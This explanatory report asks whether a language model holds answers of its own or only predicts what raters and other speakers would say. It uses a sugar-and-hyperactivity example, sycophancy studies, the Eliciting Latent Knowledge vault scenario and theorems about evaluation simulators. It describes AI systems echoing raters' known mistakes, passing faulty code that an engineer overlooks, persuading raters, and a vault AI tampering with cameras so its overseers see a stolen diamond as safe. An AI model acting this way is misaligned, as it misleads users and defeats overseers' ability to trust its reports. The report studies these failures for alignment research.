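# Does a language model have an answer of its own, apart from its predictions of what speakers would say?

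## What it means to ask a language model for its own answer

A large language model is a program that continues text, and developers build chat assistants from such programs. People who ask an assistant about their health, contracts or children usually want to know what the model takes to be true. Developers want to know this too, but much of their training rewards answers that a judge approves of, and judges make mistakes. In this report, a model's "own answer" is the answer that reports what the model itself takes to be true, if there is such a thing. An "evaluator prediction" is the model's estimate of what a given judge would say or mark as correct. Researchers disagree about whether these are two different things, or whether a language model only ever predicts what one speaker or another would say.

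### How a model produces an answer

The program works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, its neural network computes for every token in its vocabulary the probability that this token comes next. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again on the longer text. For a prompt x and an answer consisting of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

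P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Suppose the prompt is "Does sugar make children hyperactive?" and the network gives a probability of 0.8 to "No", 0.1 to "Yes", and the rest to other openings. Of a hundred runs, about eighty will begin with "No" and ten with "Yes". Each answer will tend to continue as it began, because every token depends on the ones before it. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the program favours the likeliest tokens when it picks one, and at zero it always picks the likeliest. So "the model's answer" can mean either the text produced on one run or the probability distribution that text was drawn from.

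The network gets its probabilities from pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token of books, news articles, computer code and forum threads. A model with only this training is called a base model. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that accurate prediction requires a lot of the network. For example, it has to be able to multiply to reliably continue a worked solution of 347 × 28. In a story that the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. To continue the story well, the network has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Marks and colleagues use the word "persona" for a speaker or character like these, with their own traits and opinions, whose words the model can produce.

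A base model therefore has no obvious single opinion about sugar. The likely continuation blames the cake if the text so far looks like a parent's post about a disastrous birthday party, and reports trials if it looks like a paediatric review article. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested how often models give false answers as a result, using 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a popular misconception. One question, "How does sugar affect children?", is reused in *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), a study of readers' reactions to fabricated model answers. The best model tested in 2021 was truthful on 58% of the questions, against 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. They had learned to imitate human text, including its misconceptions. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* describes a later version of the test, in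 which the model only has to pick the correct one of two answers, and reports that the strongest model tried, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to the human baseline. Picking an answer is easier than composing one, but ignorance is no longer the first explanation to consider when a model gives a wrong answer about sugar.

Developers get an assistant from a base model by writing the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and having the network continue the Assistant's turn. This works to some extent even without further training, especially if the input begins with sample conversations. Post-training then adjusts the network on many such dialogues until the Assistant responds the way the developers want. The Assistant is the persona that post-training makes the default speaker. Marks and colleagues strictly distinguish this character from the network that generates its text.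 Under their persona selection model, post-training selects and refines one persona among the many that the network has learned to produce. This distinction makes it unclear whom "you" refers to in "What do you think?"

### A rater who is wrong about sugar

Post-training commonly depends on people who compare answers. As Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, describe the usual procedure, crowd workers read several responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a preference model to predict those marks, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score highly. Suppose that one of the raters firmly believes that sugar makes children hyperactive, and that the model has seen enough of his opinions to know it. Someone now asks the model three things:

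1. Does sugar make children hyperactive?
2. What would this rater say about it?
3. What do you yourself think?

Trials suggest that sugar does not affect children's behaviour or thinking. Mark Wolraich's meta-analysis, *The effect of sugar on behavior or cognition in children* (1995), pooled 23 studies that gave children a known quantity of sugar at one time and an artificial sweetener at another, without the children, parents or research staff knowing which. The average effects on 14 kinds of measurement ranged from −0.14 to +0.30, and none was distinguishable from zero. In an earlier trial, *Effects of diets high in sucrose or aspartame* (1994), Wolraich and colleagues put 48 children on three diets for three weeks each, one high in sugar and two sweetened artificially. The 23 children whose parents had described them as sensitive to sugar showed no significant difference between the diets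 on any of 39 measures of behaviour and thinking.

The rater's mistake is easy to make. In *Effects of sugar ingestion expectancies on mother-child interactions* (1994), researchers told some mothers that their sons had just had a large dose of sugar, though every boy in the experiment had been given a placebo. These mothers rated their sons as significantly more hyperactive than did mothers who knew about the placebo. The mistake is also common. In *Dispelling the Myth* (2017), Macdonald, Germine and colleagues asked 3,045 members of the American public and 598 educators about a related claim, that children are less attentive after sugary drinks or snacks, and 59% of the public and half of the educators called it true. NIoT, a British teacher-training body, found that 75% of the trainee teachers it surveyed believed it. A pool of raters from either country would probably include many who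 make the same mistake as the rater in the example.

The "no" needs some care, because the meta-analysis could not rule out a small effect, or an effect in some children. *Nutritional Criminology* contains two criticisms of this research: industry bodies paid for some of it, and artificial sweeteners make a poor placebo because they may themselves act on the brain. *Sugar-sweetened beverage consumption and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder symptoms in children and adolescents* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) combined nine observational studies, with 461,109 participants, and found that the odds of ADHD or related symptoms were 23% higher among those who drank more sugary drinks. However, the plausible range for a new study still included no association. Children with more severe symptoms may also eat worse, as *Dietary Carbohydrates and ADHD Symptoms* (Panayotova and Hachmeriyan, 2026),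 a review of 48 studies, notes. A good answer to the parent would be that controlled trials have not found that sugar makes children hyperactive, but the long-term effects of a sugary diet are less settled.

A correct answer about the rater, on the other hand, is "yes, he would say that it does". The evidence for it is what he has said, and the answer would change if he read the meta-analysis and changed his mind. An answer about sugar is based on trials, and a surprising new trial should change it even if the rater never heard of it. If the model has a view of its own, "What do you yourself think?" calls for an answer about sugar.

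Asking a language model for its own answer is an attempt to rule out a reply given because raters would like it. Between people, "Does sugar make children hyperactive?" and "Do you think sugar makes children hyperactive?" mean nearly the same thing, since people can report what is true only by reporting what they believe is true. But a model that has learned from raters' marks could respond to the first question with the answer that raters like. A parent deciding whether to ban sweets before a long car journey needs to know what sugar does. A prediction of a rater's opinion agrees with the model's own answer when the rater is right, but it repeats the rater's error in the cases where the parent would want to consult something better informed.

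Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to agree with a user's claim, preference or self-assessment when it should correct or qualify it. Sharma and colleagues found it in all five assistants they tested in 2023. Adding a user's hesitant wrong guess to a question lowered the accuracy of the answers by up to 27%, with GPT-4 the most robust of the five. To look for a cause, they also analysed 15,000 pairs of responses that raters had compared. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the better predictors of which response a rater preferred, but raters also favoured truthful responses, and no single feature changed the odds of preference much.

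More recent work suggests that raters are less to blame. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded responses from three large sets of human comparisons and took into account whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred response was more often the more agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one set, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, but much of this was agreement with users who were right. When users made mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, raters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points in votes from an open website, but disfavoured it by 2.3 points in a collection designed to capture diverse values. So a mistaken rater can push a model towards his mistake, but it would be wrong to assume that raters in general teach flattery.

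The largest effect that Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured in models in use came from giving the model a profile of its user. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Such a profile gives a model what it would need to predict the user's opinion, but prediction cannot be the whole explanation, because a conversation with a quite different user also raised agreement.

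### Three readings of "own answer"

Asking what the model itself thinks about sugar can mean at least three things, and one model could give a different result on each.

If "you" means the default speaker, the model's own answer is whatever the Assistant says when nobody has asked it to play another part or hinted at the answer they want. This is easy to test by asking neutrally several times, then asking again as a parent who is certain that the cake was to blame, and seeing whether the answer changes. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) relies on such a comparison. It defines sycophantic agreement as echoing a false claim against the answer the model would otherwise have given, and its experiments use only questions that the model gets right under a neutral prompt. But a neutral prompt is still a prompt, so this approach needs an argument for why the answer to it should count as the model's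 own and the answer to the parent should not.

One can also look for the model's own answer in its activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes between the prompt and the next token. These might mark the claim about sugar as false while the Assistant is agreeing with the parent, and there would then be some case for calling what they encode the model's own answer. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites work from 2025 that traced sycophancy to the late layers, where alignment with the user overrode factual knowledge that the network had learned. That fits this reading, provided that "knowledge" means more than an ability to produce the right answer to a different prompt. The usual test is a truth probe, a simple classifier that tells true statements from false ones by the activations alone. One trains it on uncontroversial statements and then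 applies it to the claim about sugar while the model is giving the answer that pleases the rater.

A model's own answer can also mean the one that stays the same from prompt to prompt. A person who thinks that sugar doesn't make children hyperactive will say so when asked, bet accordingly, and see no reason to keep cake from an excitable child. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured this kind of consistency. They gave a model 16 different prompts about each of several hundred cases, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. From the responses to some of the prompts, they inferred a single hidden number, a degree of belief, and used it to predict the remaining responses. If the predictions fail, the model has no single answer in this sense. For the most capable models, the predictions were accurate. Smolin and Wilder leave open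 whether the belief belongs to the base model, one running conversation or a persona.

The question "What do you yourself think?" is also text, and the network continues it with words the Assistant would probably say, much as it would continue "The rater replied" with words the rater would probably say. Bryan Wilder asks in an essay whether a language model is a platform that can simulate many agents with different beliefs, or an agent with its own beliefs beneath the personas.

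## How an honest answer differs formally from a prediction of the evaluator

Developers cannot directly reward a model for reporting what it takes to be true, because they have no independent record of what that is. They can instead collect questions that people answer reliably, train the model on those answers, and hope that it will answer harder questions to the best of its own knowledge. Paul Christiano, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, argued in several posts in 2021 that the model might learn to answer honestly, or it might learn to predict how a human would answer. Nobody could tell which it had learned by looking at its answers to questions that people get right.

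*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a follow-up by one of his collaborators, writes the two possibilities as short programs. Both programs start from the same model of the world and deduce the same statements from it. The honest program translates the question into the language of those statements, finds the answer and translates it back into English. The mimicking program looks for a deduced statement of the form "the human answers *a* to question *q*" and outputs *a*. It can treat the question as a string of characters, without interpreting it.

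Suppose the human is the rater who believes that sugar makes children hyperactive. The deduced statements may then include both "sugar has no such effect" and "the rater answers 'yes'". The honest program outputs "no" and the mimicking program outputs "yes", although they differ only in their last step. So a model's own answer can differ from its prediction of the evaluator's answer without the model having two sets of beliefs. It only needs beliefs about both sugar and the rater, and its training affects which of them its answers are about.

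### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagined a building called the SmartVault, where an AI system guards a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then searches for actions whose predicted footage people would like. Some of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. A plan might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing the diamond after a thief has taken it.

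People would approve of the predicted footage in either case. But the predictor could hardly predict the footage correctly without accounting for the tampering, so it has information that the people watching lack. Christiano and colleagues call this latent knowledge. To extract it, developers could add a "reporter" that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They would train the reporter on simple scenarios, in which a weak AI runs the vault and people can tell what happened.

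To work out what the reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people each reason with a Bayes net, which is a network of variables linked by probabilities. The people's net has a variable for where the diamond is, with values like "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for every position in space, whose value is whatever is at that position. One possible reporter, the direct translator, searches the positions for the diamond and reports which of the people's options its position falls under. Another, the human simulator, takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor and answers with what a person would conclude from them.

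The Alignment Research Center later offered prizes for ways of telling these reporters apart, and its *ELK prize results* compares them in two worlds. In the first, the diamond is safe. In the second, a thief has stolen it and hacked the camera, so the footage is identical. When asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, the human simulator answers "yes" in both worlds because it works from the same footage. The direct translator answers "yes" in the first world and "no" in the second.

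Turning this comparison into a rule for training is harder. Some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator uses little of that state. The Alignment Research Center replied that a reporter could use the state as a random seed to pick one of the many stories that fit the footage. Its answers would then vary with the state but have nothing to do with where the diamond is.

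Ordinary training doesn't guarantee a direct translator either. If people label every training scenario correctly, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers and so have the same error. Training could then produce either one, depending on which gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a network little by little to reduce its error) happens to find. If people make a mistake, the human simulator has a lower error because it copies the mistake.

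A direct translator can be more complex than a human simulator, so training that favours simple solutions may not find it. The translator needs a sort of dictionary between the predictor's variables and people's, and this gets longer as the predictor's net gets bigger and stranger. The simulator needs a whole model of how people reason, but that model doesn't grow with the predictor. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. If people in such a world recognise a spaceship by how it moves, the dictionary has to spell out its entire pattern of cells, and for a large enough spaceship this description is longer than the people's own rules of thumb.

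*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* treats it as quite plausible that a predictor which already models people will supply most of the dictionary without extra work, but gives two cases in which this would fail. If the predictor represents people as collections of neurons, there may be no easy way to read off what their words mean. If it represents people's language together with their biases, the simplest dictionary to copy out would include their mistakes.

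All of this relies on an intuitive notion of what the predictor knows. Christiano and colleagues say that they have no formal definition of knowledge, but they list signs that together would be strong evidence of it. For instance, some feature of the AI's computation should reliably track the fact in question, and the AI should perform well because of this tracking. It is easy to accept that these signs are present in the vault example. Language models already seemed a less clear case to them in 2021. They thought that such models might become harder to understand as they improved, and that it would then be uncertain whether a model was using words to explain its own beliefs or to predict what a human would say.

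### Honesty as a best guess

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) supplies the missing definitions. It uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows between variables show what influences what. Most of the variables describe the world, one is the agent's decision, and one is the reward. An arrow into the decision represents information the agent has when it decides. In the paper's example, an AI weather reporter receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, along with a question. The question might be about sunshine, which influences the measurements but isn't one of them. Sunshine is then "latent" for the agent. If it is also latent for the developers, they can't make the reward depend on it.

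A question points to a variable Y, and an answer names one of its possible values. Friedl and colleagues then distinguish two versions of the diagram. The true causal model records how the world in fact works, and the agent's subjective model records how the agent takes it to work. An answer is truthful if it names the actual value of Y. It is honest if it names the value that is most probable according to the subjective model. If B(Y = y | o) is the probability that the subjective model gives to the value y once the agent has observed o, the answer y is honest when

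B(Y = y | o) ≥ B(Y = y′ | o) for every possible value y′.

An agent counts as honest only if all its answers are, including those it would give if circumstances changed.

A football referee who relies on his linesmen can be honest without being truthful, as when they are right 99% of the time and he repeats one of their rare mistakes. Another referee wrongly believes that his linesmen have taken bribes, so he overrules a correct call. He is still honest, because he says what he thinks most likely. He had all the information he needed, and made the mistake because his model of the linesmen was wrong.

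Honesty in this sense requires an agent to give its best guess, but not to indicate how sure it is. A model that gives a probability of 55% to "sugar has no effect on behaviour" and one that gives it 99% are both honest if they answer "no" to the parent. Friedl and colleagues chose this definition partly because language models mostly assert things in conversation, and they note that a question asking for a degree of confidence would need a different definition. This limitation matters in the sugar example, since the parent would presumably like to know how sure the model is.

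The evaluator comes in as one more variable, E, the answer that the evaluator judges to be correct. An agent gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches E and 0 if it doesn't. Friedl and colleagues call an agent an evaluation simulator if it says what the evaluator believes to be true. They prefer this term to "human simulator" because the evaluator could equally be an automated system. An agent can't always observe the evaluator's verdict before answering, so in their proofs the simulator gives the verdict that is most likely on the information it has. Once the agent's subjective model is accurate, the two kinds of answer are:

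- honest answer: the value y with the highest B(Y = y | o)
- simulated answer: the value y with the highest B(E = y | o)

B and o are the same in both lines. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.05 to sugar making children hyperactive and 0.97 to this rater saying that it does. Its honest answer is "no" and its simulated answer is "yes". If it answers "yes", it still has its own answer but isn't giving it. The distinction is well defined, provided a single B assigns probabilities to claims about both sugar and the rater.

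Developers have no direct access to B, but they may be able to reward honesty by rewarding truth. An agent that earns a point for each true answer maximizes its expected score by giving the answer it considers most probable. So if an infallible video review checked every call the referee made, he would have a reason to be honest even when he was mistaken. Friedl and colleagues also prove that honest and truthful answers coincide for an agent that is capable enough and whose observations settle the value of Y. In outline, an agent's subjective model approaches the true one as the agent becomes more capable. If the true model assigns the right answer a probability of 1, then once the agent is capable enough, its subjective model assigns that answer a probability above one half, which makes it the agent's best guess.

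The proof depends on an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about robustly capable agents, which choose the best policy under every change of circumstances. If a robustly capable weather reporter learned that its wind gauge had jammed, it would estimate the wind from other measurements instead. Very roughly, Richens and Everitt proved that an agent can adapt like this to every possible change only if it has learned what causes what.

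### One hundred code snippets

Real evaluators make mistakes. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an agent that judges whether pieces of code are correct and receives a human engineer's labels as feedback. Suppose that there are 100 snippets, that the agent can tell which of them work, and that the engineer always forgets to consider empty lists as input and therefore passes 10 faulty snippets. An agent that answers honestly agrees with the engineer on the other 90 and earns 90 points. An agent that has learned what the engineer overlooks can pass the 10 faulty snippets too and earn 100.

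Friedl and colleagues define a learnable mistake as a case in which, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. Their Theorem 5.1 states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and is the evaluation simulator. Reward depends on matching the evaluator, so the best policy is to repeat the mistake, and a robustly capable agent by definition follows the best policy. Because its subjective model is accurate, the agent assigns a higher probability to a different answer from the one it gives, so it isn't reporting its best guess.

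Mistakes that nobody can predict don't make simulated answers differ from honest ones. If the engineer is careful but mislabels each snippet at random with a probability of 10%, the true label is still the one he is most likely to give. Honest and simulated answers are therefore the same, and earn 90 points on average. The sugar rater, like the engineer who forgets about empty lists, instead makes the same mistake every time, so a model can learn to anticipate it.

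Now suppose that the engineer makes no mistakes during training. Both agents earn 100 points.

| How the engineer labels 100 training snippets | Points for honest answers | Points for simulated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly passes 10, always for the same reason | 90 | 100 |
| Mislabels each with a probability of 10%, at random | 90 on average | 90 on average |
| Labels all correctly | 100 | 100 |

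Even if the agent is wrong about some of the snippets, its honest and simulated answers earn the same reward. Suppose it wrongly believes that 5 of the working snippets are faulty, and knows that the engineer labels everything correctly. It will expect him to reject those 5, so both answers earn 95.

The difference appears when someone uses the agent on code that the engineer couldn't have judged. Suppose 40 of 100 new snippets contain faults too subtle for him to detect, but the agent can detect them. Its honest answers are then right about all 100, while answers that simulate the engineer's are wrong about those 40, where the user most needed help.

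Theorem 5.2 is about this kind of case. It applies when four conditions hold:

1. The training reward corresponds to the evaluator's best guess.
2. The evaluator makes no mistakes in the circumstances used for training.
3. The evaluator does make mistakes in some other circumstances.
4. The training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in the training circumstances.

Friedl and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the strategy may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. They compare two goals, saying what is true and saying what the evaluator believes. The same policies are best for both goals during training, so an agent that always aims to agree with the evaluator does as well in training as one that aims to tell the truth. But the simulator will give false answers when the evaluator's beliefs are false.

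The word "impossibility" in their title could easily mislead, because they show only that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee honesty. They do not show that training usually produces a simulator, or give any probability that it will. The result also depends heavily on the fourth condition. A training strategy is "indifferent" between two agents if, for all the developers know, it might produce either. This condition would not hold if the developers had good reason to think that gradient descent favours direct translation. Christiano and colleagues spend much of their report looking for such a reason, or for a penalty that would create one. They found none that worked in every case they could think of, though Christiano put the chance that a solution exists even for the worst case at perhaps 50%. The theorem also doesn't cover feedback based on the network's internal activations,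 which is one reason for the interest in truth probes.

Theorem 5.1 is stronger because it covers every robustly capable agent, not just one that training may produce. Taken literally, it means that a single predictable mistake by the rater is enough to make such an agent answer dishonestly. But it concerns agents that earn every point available, and actual training usually stops short of that. A model could be honest in all 100 cases and miss the 10 points. Christiano and colleagues expect a learner that already tends to be honest to stay honest despite a few errors in its data. If 10,000 examples were enough to train an honest reporter, they say, any error rate well below one in 10,000 would be acceptable. They also suggest penalising an answer only when people are confident that some alternative is better. That would help where human judgement is arbitrary or uncertain, but not with the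 rater's view of sugar, because he is quite confident about it.

### What the definitions take for granted

Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the true model share a set of variables, and that every question unambiguously refers to one of them. This sets aside the hardest part of the vault example, where the predictor represents positions in space but has no variable for where the diamond is. They acknowledge this gap and ask what it would mean to answer honestly about something that corresponds to nothing in one's model of the world. "Hyperactive" may be a word for such a thing. Parents, teachers and psychiatrists apply it to different behaviour, and a model might represent each of these uses without having a separate variable for hyperactivity. The model would then have no most probable answer to a question about hyperactivity until someone said which use they meant.

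The agent must also observe its inputs correctly, and the evaluator is assumed to reason with the true causal model, although it may lack information. Friedl and colleagues call this last assumption overly optimistic. The sugar rater violates it because he has a false belief about what causes what, which he could keep even after reading the same reports as everyone else. A fuller treatment would give him a subjective model too. An agent could learn his mistakes just as well, and Theorem 5.1 requires only that the agent can anticipate them.

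Theorem 5.1 also requires that the agent's answer not affect anything the reward depends on, apart from affecting the reward directly. This condition fits ordinary post-training badly. The engineer has to decide whether a snippet works without being influenced by what the agent says about it, but raters of chat assistants read the responses before judging them. A well-written paragraph in favour of the sugar theory might persuade a rater who had no opinion. A model that learned to persuade raters would be changing the evaluator's verdict as well as predicting it. Theorem 5.2 doesn't need this condition, because its claim is only that a suitable simulator exists and that training might produce it.

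For language models, the most important assumption is that there is one agent with one subjective model. B in the definition of honesty is the probability that the agent assigns to a fact, while the network outputs probabilities for the next word. A probability of 0.8 for the word "No" therefore can't be taken as the value of B("sugar has no effect"). A base model can continue a parent's post and a review article differently without changing its estimate of what sugar does.

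An agent with one subjective model can still give different answers to different prompts, because the prompt is part of what it observes and it should change its answer when it learns something relevant. If the prompt contains the results of a large new trial, B can change a good deal, but if it contains only a parent's certainty that the cake was to blame, B should barely change and an honest agent's answer should stay the same. All the answers have to follow from one set of probabilities, updated on different observations. On the simulator view, a network's answers may not share one set of probabilities, because the network is a source of many speakers with beliefs of their own.

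Neither theorem shows that a language model meets the assumption. Richens and Everitt's result implies that any agent that adapted optimally to every change of circumstances would have an internal model of the world, but that is a demanding condition, and Friedl and colleagues report no experiment on whether any language model satisfies it. They say their results also hold for systems that answer questions without pursuing goals in the world. The results could therefore apply to a chat model that isn't an agent in any ambitious sense, provided it has a B.

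Friedl and colleagues are cautious about whether AI systems have beliefs. They note that philosophers have no universally accepted theory of belief and that ascribing beliefs to AI is controversial, partly because it risks treating machines as people. They also think that many theories would allow some AI systems to have beliefs, and they use the word in what they describe as a common-sense way, without any commitment to mind or consciousness. In their mathematics, an agent's beliefs are its subjective causal model. This definition is enough to prove theorems, but it doesn't explain how to find such a model in a network. They mention two families of theories that would suggest different places to look. Representationalists identify beliefs with internal representations, so they would examine the network's activations. Dispositionalists define belief by how it corresponds to behaviour, so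 they would examine how the network behaves across many situations.

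## The objection that every answer is a prediction of some speaker

The simulator view holds that a language model only simulates many speakers. If so, a parent who asks the model what it thinks about sugar gets a prediction of what one more of those speakers would say.

### A rule for continuing text

The view takes its name from *Simulators*, an essay by a researcher who writes as janus. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' Simulators*, the essay appeared in September 2022, just before ChatGPT. Its main example is GPT-3 used as a base model. janus argued that GPT is none of the three kinds of AI that people worried about AI safety mostly imagined at the time: agents that pursue goals, genies that follow orders and oracles that answer questions. GPT's training rewards a realistic continuation of the text, and a realistic continuation of a confused person's post repeats the confusion.

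janus compares the network to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a student who passes an exam and one who fails it, and nobody concludes that physics hasn't mastered the course. In the same way, one network can continue the words of a character who knows about sugar and of a character who doesn't. janus calls the network a simulator and the characters simulacra, and attributes the goals and opinions to the characters.

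janus sees no evidence that a language model's characters are parts played by a performer with views of its own. A performer who cared about predicting text should, for example, try to make the text easier to predict or resist being switched off. Training gives a base model no reason to do either, because it scores the model only on text that already exists, never on the consequences of what the model writes.

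This argument has less force for today's assistants, because post-training rewards a model for the responses it writes. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation*, a later introduction to janus's work, acknowledges that this stage deserves attention in its own right. But a chatbot still gets most of its knowledge of the world from predictive training, so we can't dismiss the simulator view as applying only to older models.

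### A mixture of speakers

In its simplest version, the view treats the probability of an answer as a sum over the speakers who might be talking:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(speaker | prompt) · P(answer | speaker, prompt)

The first factor is the weight the prompt gives to a speaker. The second is the probability that this speaker would give the answer.

Suppose that a parent asks whether sugar makes children hyperactive, and that only two speakers might be answering. An expert gives the true answer 95% of the time and a layman gives it 30% of the time. (All these numbers are invented.) If the prompt gives the expert a weight of 0.6 and the layman 0.4, the probability of a true answer is

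0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.69

Now the parent adds "What do you yourself think?" Perhaps people put this question more often to someone who knows the subject, so the weights move to 0.8 and 0.2:

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.82

The phrase has raised the probability of a true answer by 13 percentage points only by changing the mix of speakers. Neither the expert nor the layman knows more than before. By Bayes' rule, the phrase would have this effect if it were about 2.7 times as likely to occur in a prompt that an expert answers as in one that a layman answers. If people mostly use the phrase on forums where parents swap opinions, it might instead move the weights to 0.4 for the expert and 0.6 for the layman, and the probability of a true answer would fall to 56%. In neither case has the parent received a view that the model holds separately from its speakers.

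The formula is a general rule of probability, so by itself it proves nothing about language models. One could divide up a person's answers by her mood in the same way. The formula becomes informative if the network estimates who is speaking and uses this estimate to choose its words. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argued that language models sometimes do both, and built a small example to show how.

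Andreas's example is an encyclopedia with three kinds of author: some believe one set of statements, some believe another, and some believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author, whose kind is unlabeled. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small network to predict them. Of the articles that the network then wrote, 31% fitted the first kind of author, 33% the second, and 36% only the third. From the network's activations at the fifth token of a new article, a simple classifier identified the kind of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average activations for the first kind of author, 89% of what it wrote fitted that kind. So the network had learned to represent the author, and the representation affected what it wrote.

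The encyclopedia's articles contradict one another, so this network has no opinion about their subject matter. Andreas generalizes this in a footnote, arguing that if people with incompatible beliefs wrote a model's training text, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to encode a belief about any proposition. He says that beliefs exist only for the individual agents it is modelling at the time.

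The encyclopedia example can't support so general a conclusion, because what its authors write depends only on which kind of author they are. A network could therefore predict them as well as possible without estimating any facts. But what paediatricians write in a review article depends partly on what happened to the children in the trials, so estimating those outcomes can help a network predict what they write.

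Andreas's evidence from real text is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained on 82 million Amazon reviews. One neuron tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. It predicted whether a rating was good or bad with 92% accuracy, although the network had never seen a rating, and fixing the neuron at a high or low value made the network write praise or complaints. This is good evidence that a network can represent a speaker's attitude and use it to generate text. An attitude to a product is much less than a set of beliefs, though, and Andreas doesn't claim that models infer speakers reliably. A GPT-3 model he tried contradicted itself, writing that someone had never eaten grilled cheese before her mother died and that her mother had always made it for her as a child.

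### Speakers who aren't settled in advance

janus thinks that the image of a prompt selecting one agent from a distribution misses something essential. Most prompts never occurred in the training text. A network that continues them sensibly must work out what a new character would do in a new situation, much as a reader can understand a sentence that nobody has written before. Some of what it simulates isn't an agent at all.

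The prompt also grows with every token, so the speakers' weights change during the answer, partly by chance. Suppose the expert's weight is 0.6, the layman's is 0.4, and the program happens to draw "Yes, it does". An expert would say this 5% of the time and a layman 70%, so the expert's weight drops to about 0.1, and the rest of the answer will probably sound like a layman's. If the program had drawn "No", the expert's weight would have risen to about 0.83.

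Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds brought this out in 2023 with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays the game chooses an object first and then answers questions about it. A model can say that it has chosen an object without having settled on one. Its answers will be consistent, and at the end it will name an object that fits them. But if the program goes back and draws the last reply again, the model may name a different object that fits just as well. There is then no answer to the question of what it had in mind all along. (A model that writes down its choice in a private passage of reasoning before the first question does have an object in mind, because the choice is now part of the text.)

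This game has no definite object, unlike Andreas's encyclopedia, where there is always a definite author to infer. Shanahan and colleagues therefore describe a chatbot as playing many possible characters at once and ruling some out as the conversation goes on.

nostalgebraist (2025), in *the void*, applies a similar thought to the Assistant. Developers first asked base models to write the part of an AI assistant when there were hardly any such assistants to have read about. Their descriptions of the character left out most of what would make a person predictable, so the network had to fill in the rest. A comment on *the void* objects that this underestimates how Anthropic trains Claude. It starts from a character with many described traits, and training repeatedly checks Claude's responses against the description. A fuller description would give the parent a more definite speaker to question.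 However, nostalgebraist wrote in April 2026 that assistant personas seemed to be getting less coherent, and labelled this a subjective observation.

### The argument step by step

None of these writers sets out a formal argument that a model has no answer of its own, but one can put it together from what they say. It begins with three premises:

1. A language model answers a prompt by predicting how the text would continue.
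2. How the text would continue depends on who is speaking.
3. A request for the model's own view is part of the text, so it can affect the answer only by affecting this prediction.

It follows that a model's answer is always relative to a speaker. This is the weak form of the objection. The strong form needs two more premises:

4. Beliefs belong to the speakers, and the network has none apart from theirs.
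5. Nothing makes any one of the speakers the model itself.

If these are also true, there is no fact about what the model's own answer is. Asking what the model thinks about sugar would be like asking what the library thinks about sugar.

Someone can reject the strong form by rejecting either of the last two premises. If the network has beliefs of its own, the model's own answer could be the one that reports them, whichever speaker gives it. If one speaker has a special claim to be the model, the model's own answer could be what that speaker believes. Under the persona selection model, the Assistant is an obvious candidate for that speaker.

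Andreas's footnote comes close to the fourth premise. janus is less definite, writing that GPT stores a vast amount of knowledge and that a prompt may fail to bring out what the model "actually" knows. The quotation marks are janus's, but the remark would make little sense if there were nothing to bring out. Popular writing is sometimes bolder, as when the journalist Benj Edwards, quoted in Willison (2025), calls the output of a language model "a voice emanating from no one at all".

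The weak form of this objection is hard to deny. Even Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), who defend the possibility that language models have beliefs, accept it in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They grant that clever prompting can't reveal what a model really thinks independently of the text, because anything in the prompt or missing from it can affect the response. They also doubt that a model introspects when asked about its beliefs, since it only needs to give a reasonable answer that fits its training.

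But something similar is true of people. Levinstein and Herrmann mention experiments in which people choose differently when the same options are worded differently. Some economists reply that the wording may have given the participants information, because they could reasonably wonder why the experimenter chose it. Nobody infers from these experiments that the participants had no beliefs. Kind (2025), in *Humans Are Voids Too*, goes further and suggests that a person who speaks as herself is speaking as a character she has chosen. She might talk differently to her doctor than to her friends, and an actor can say things on stage that he thinks are false.

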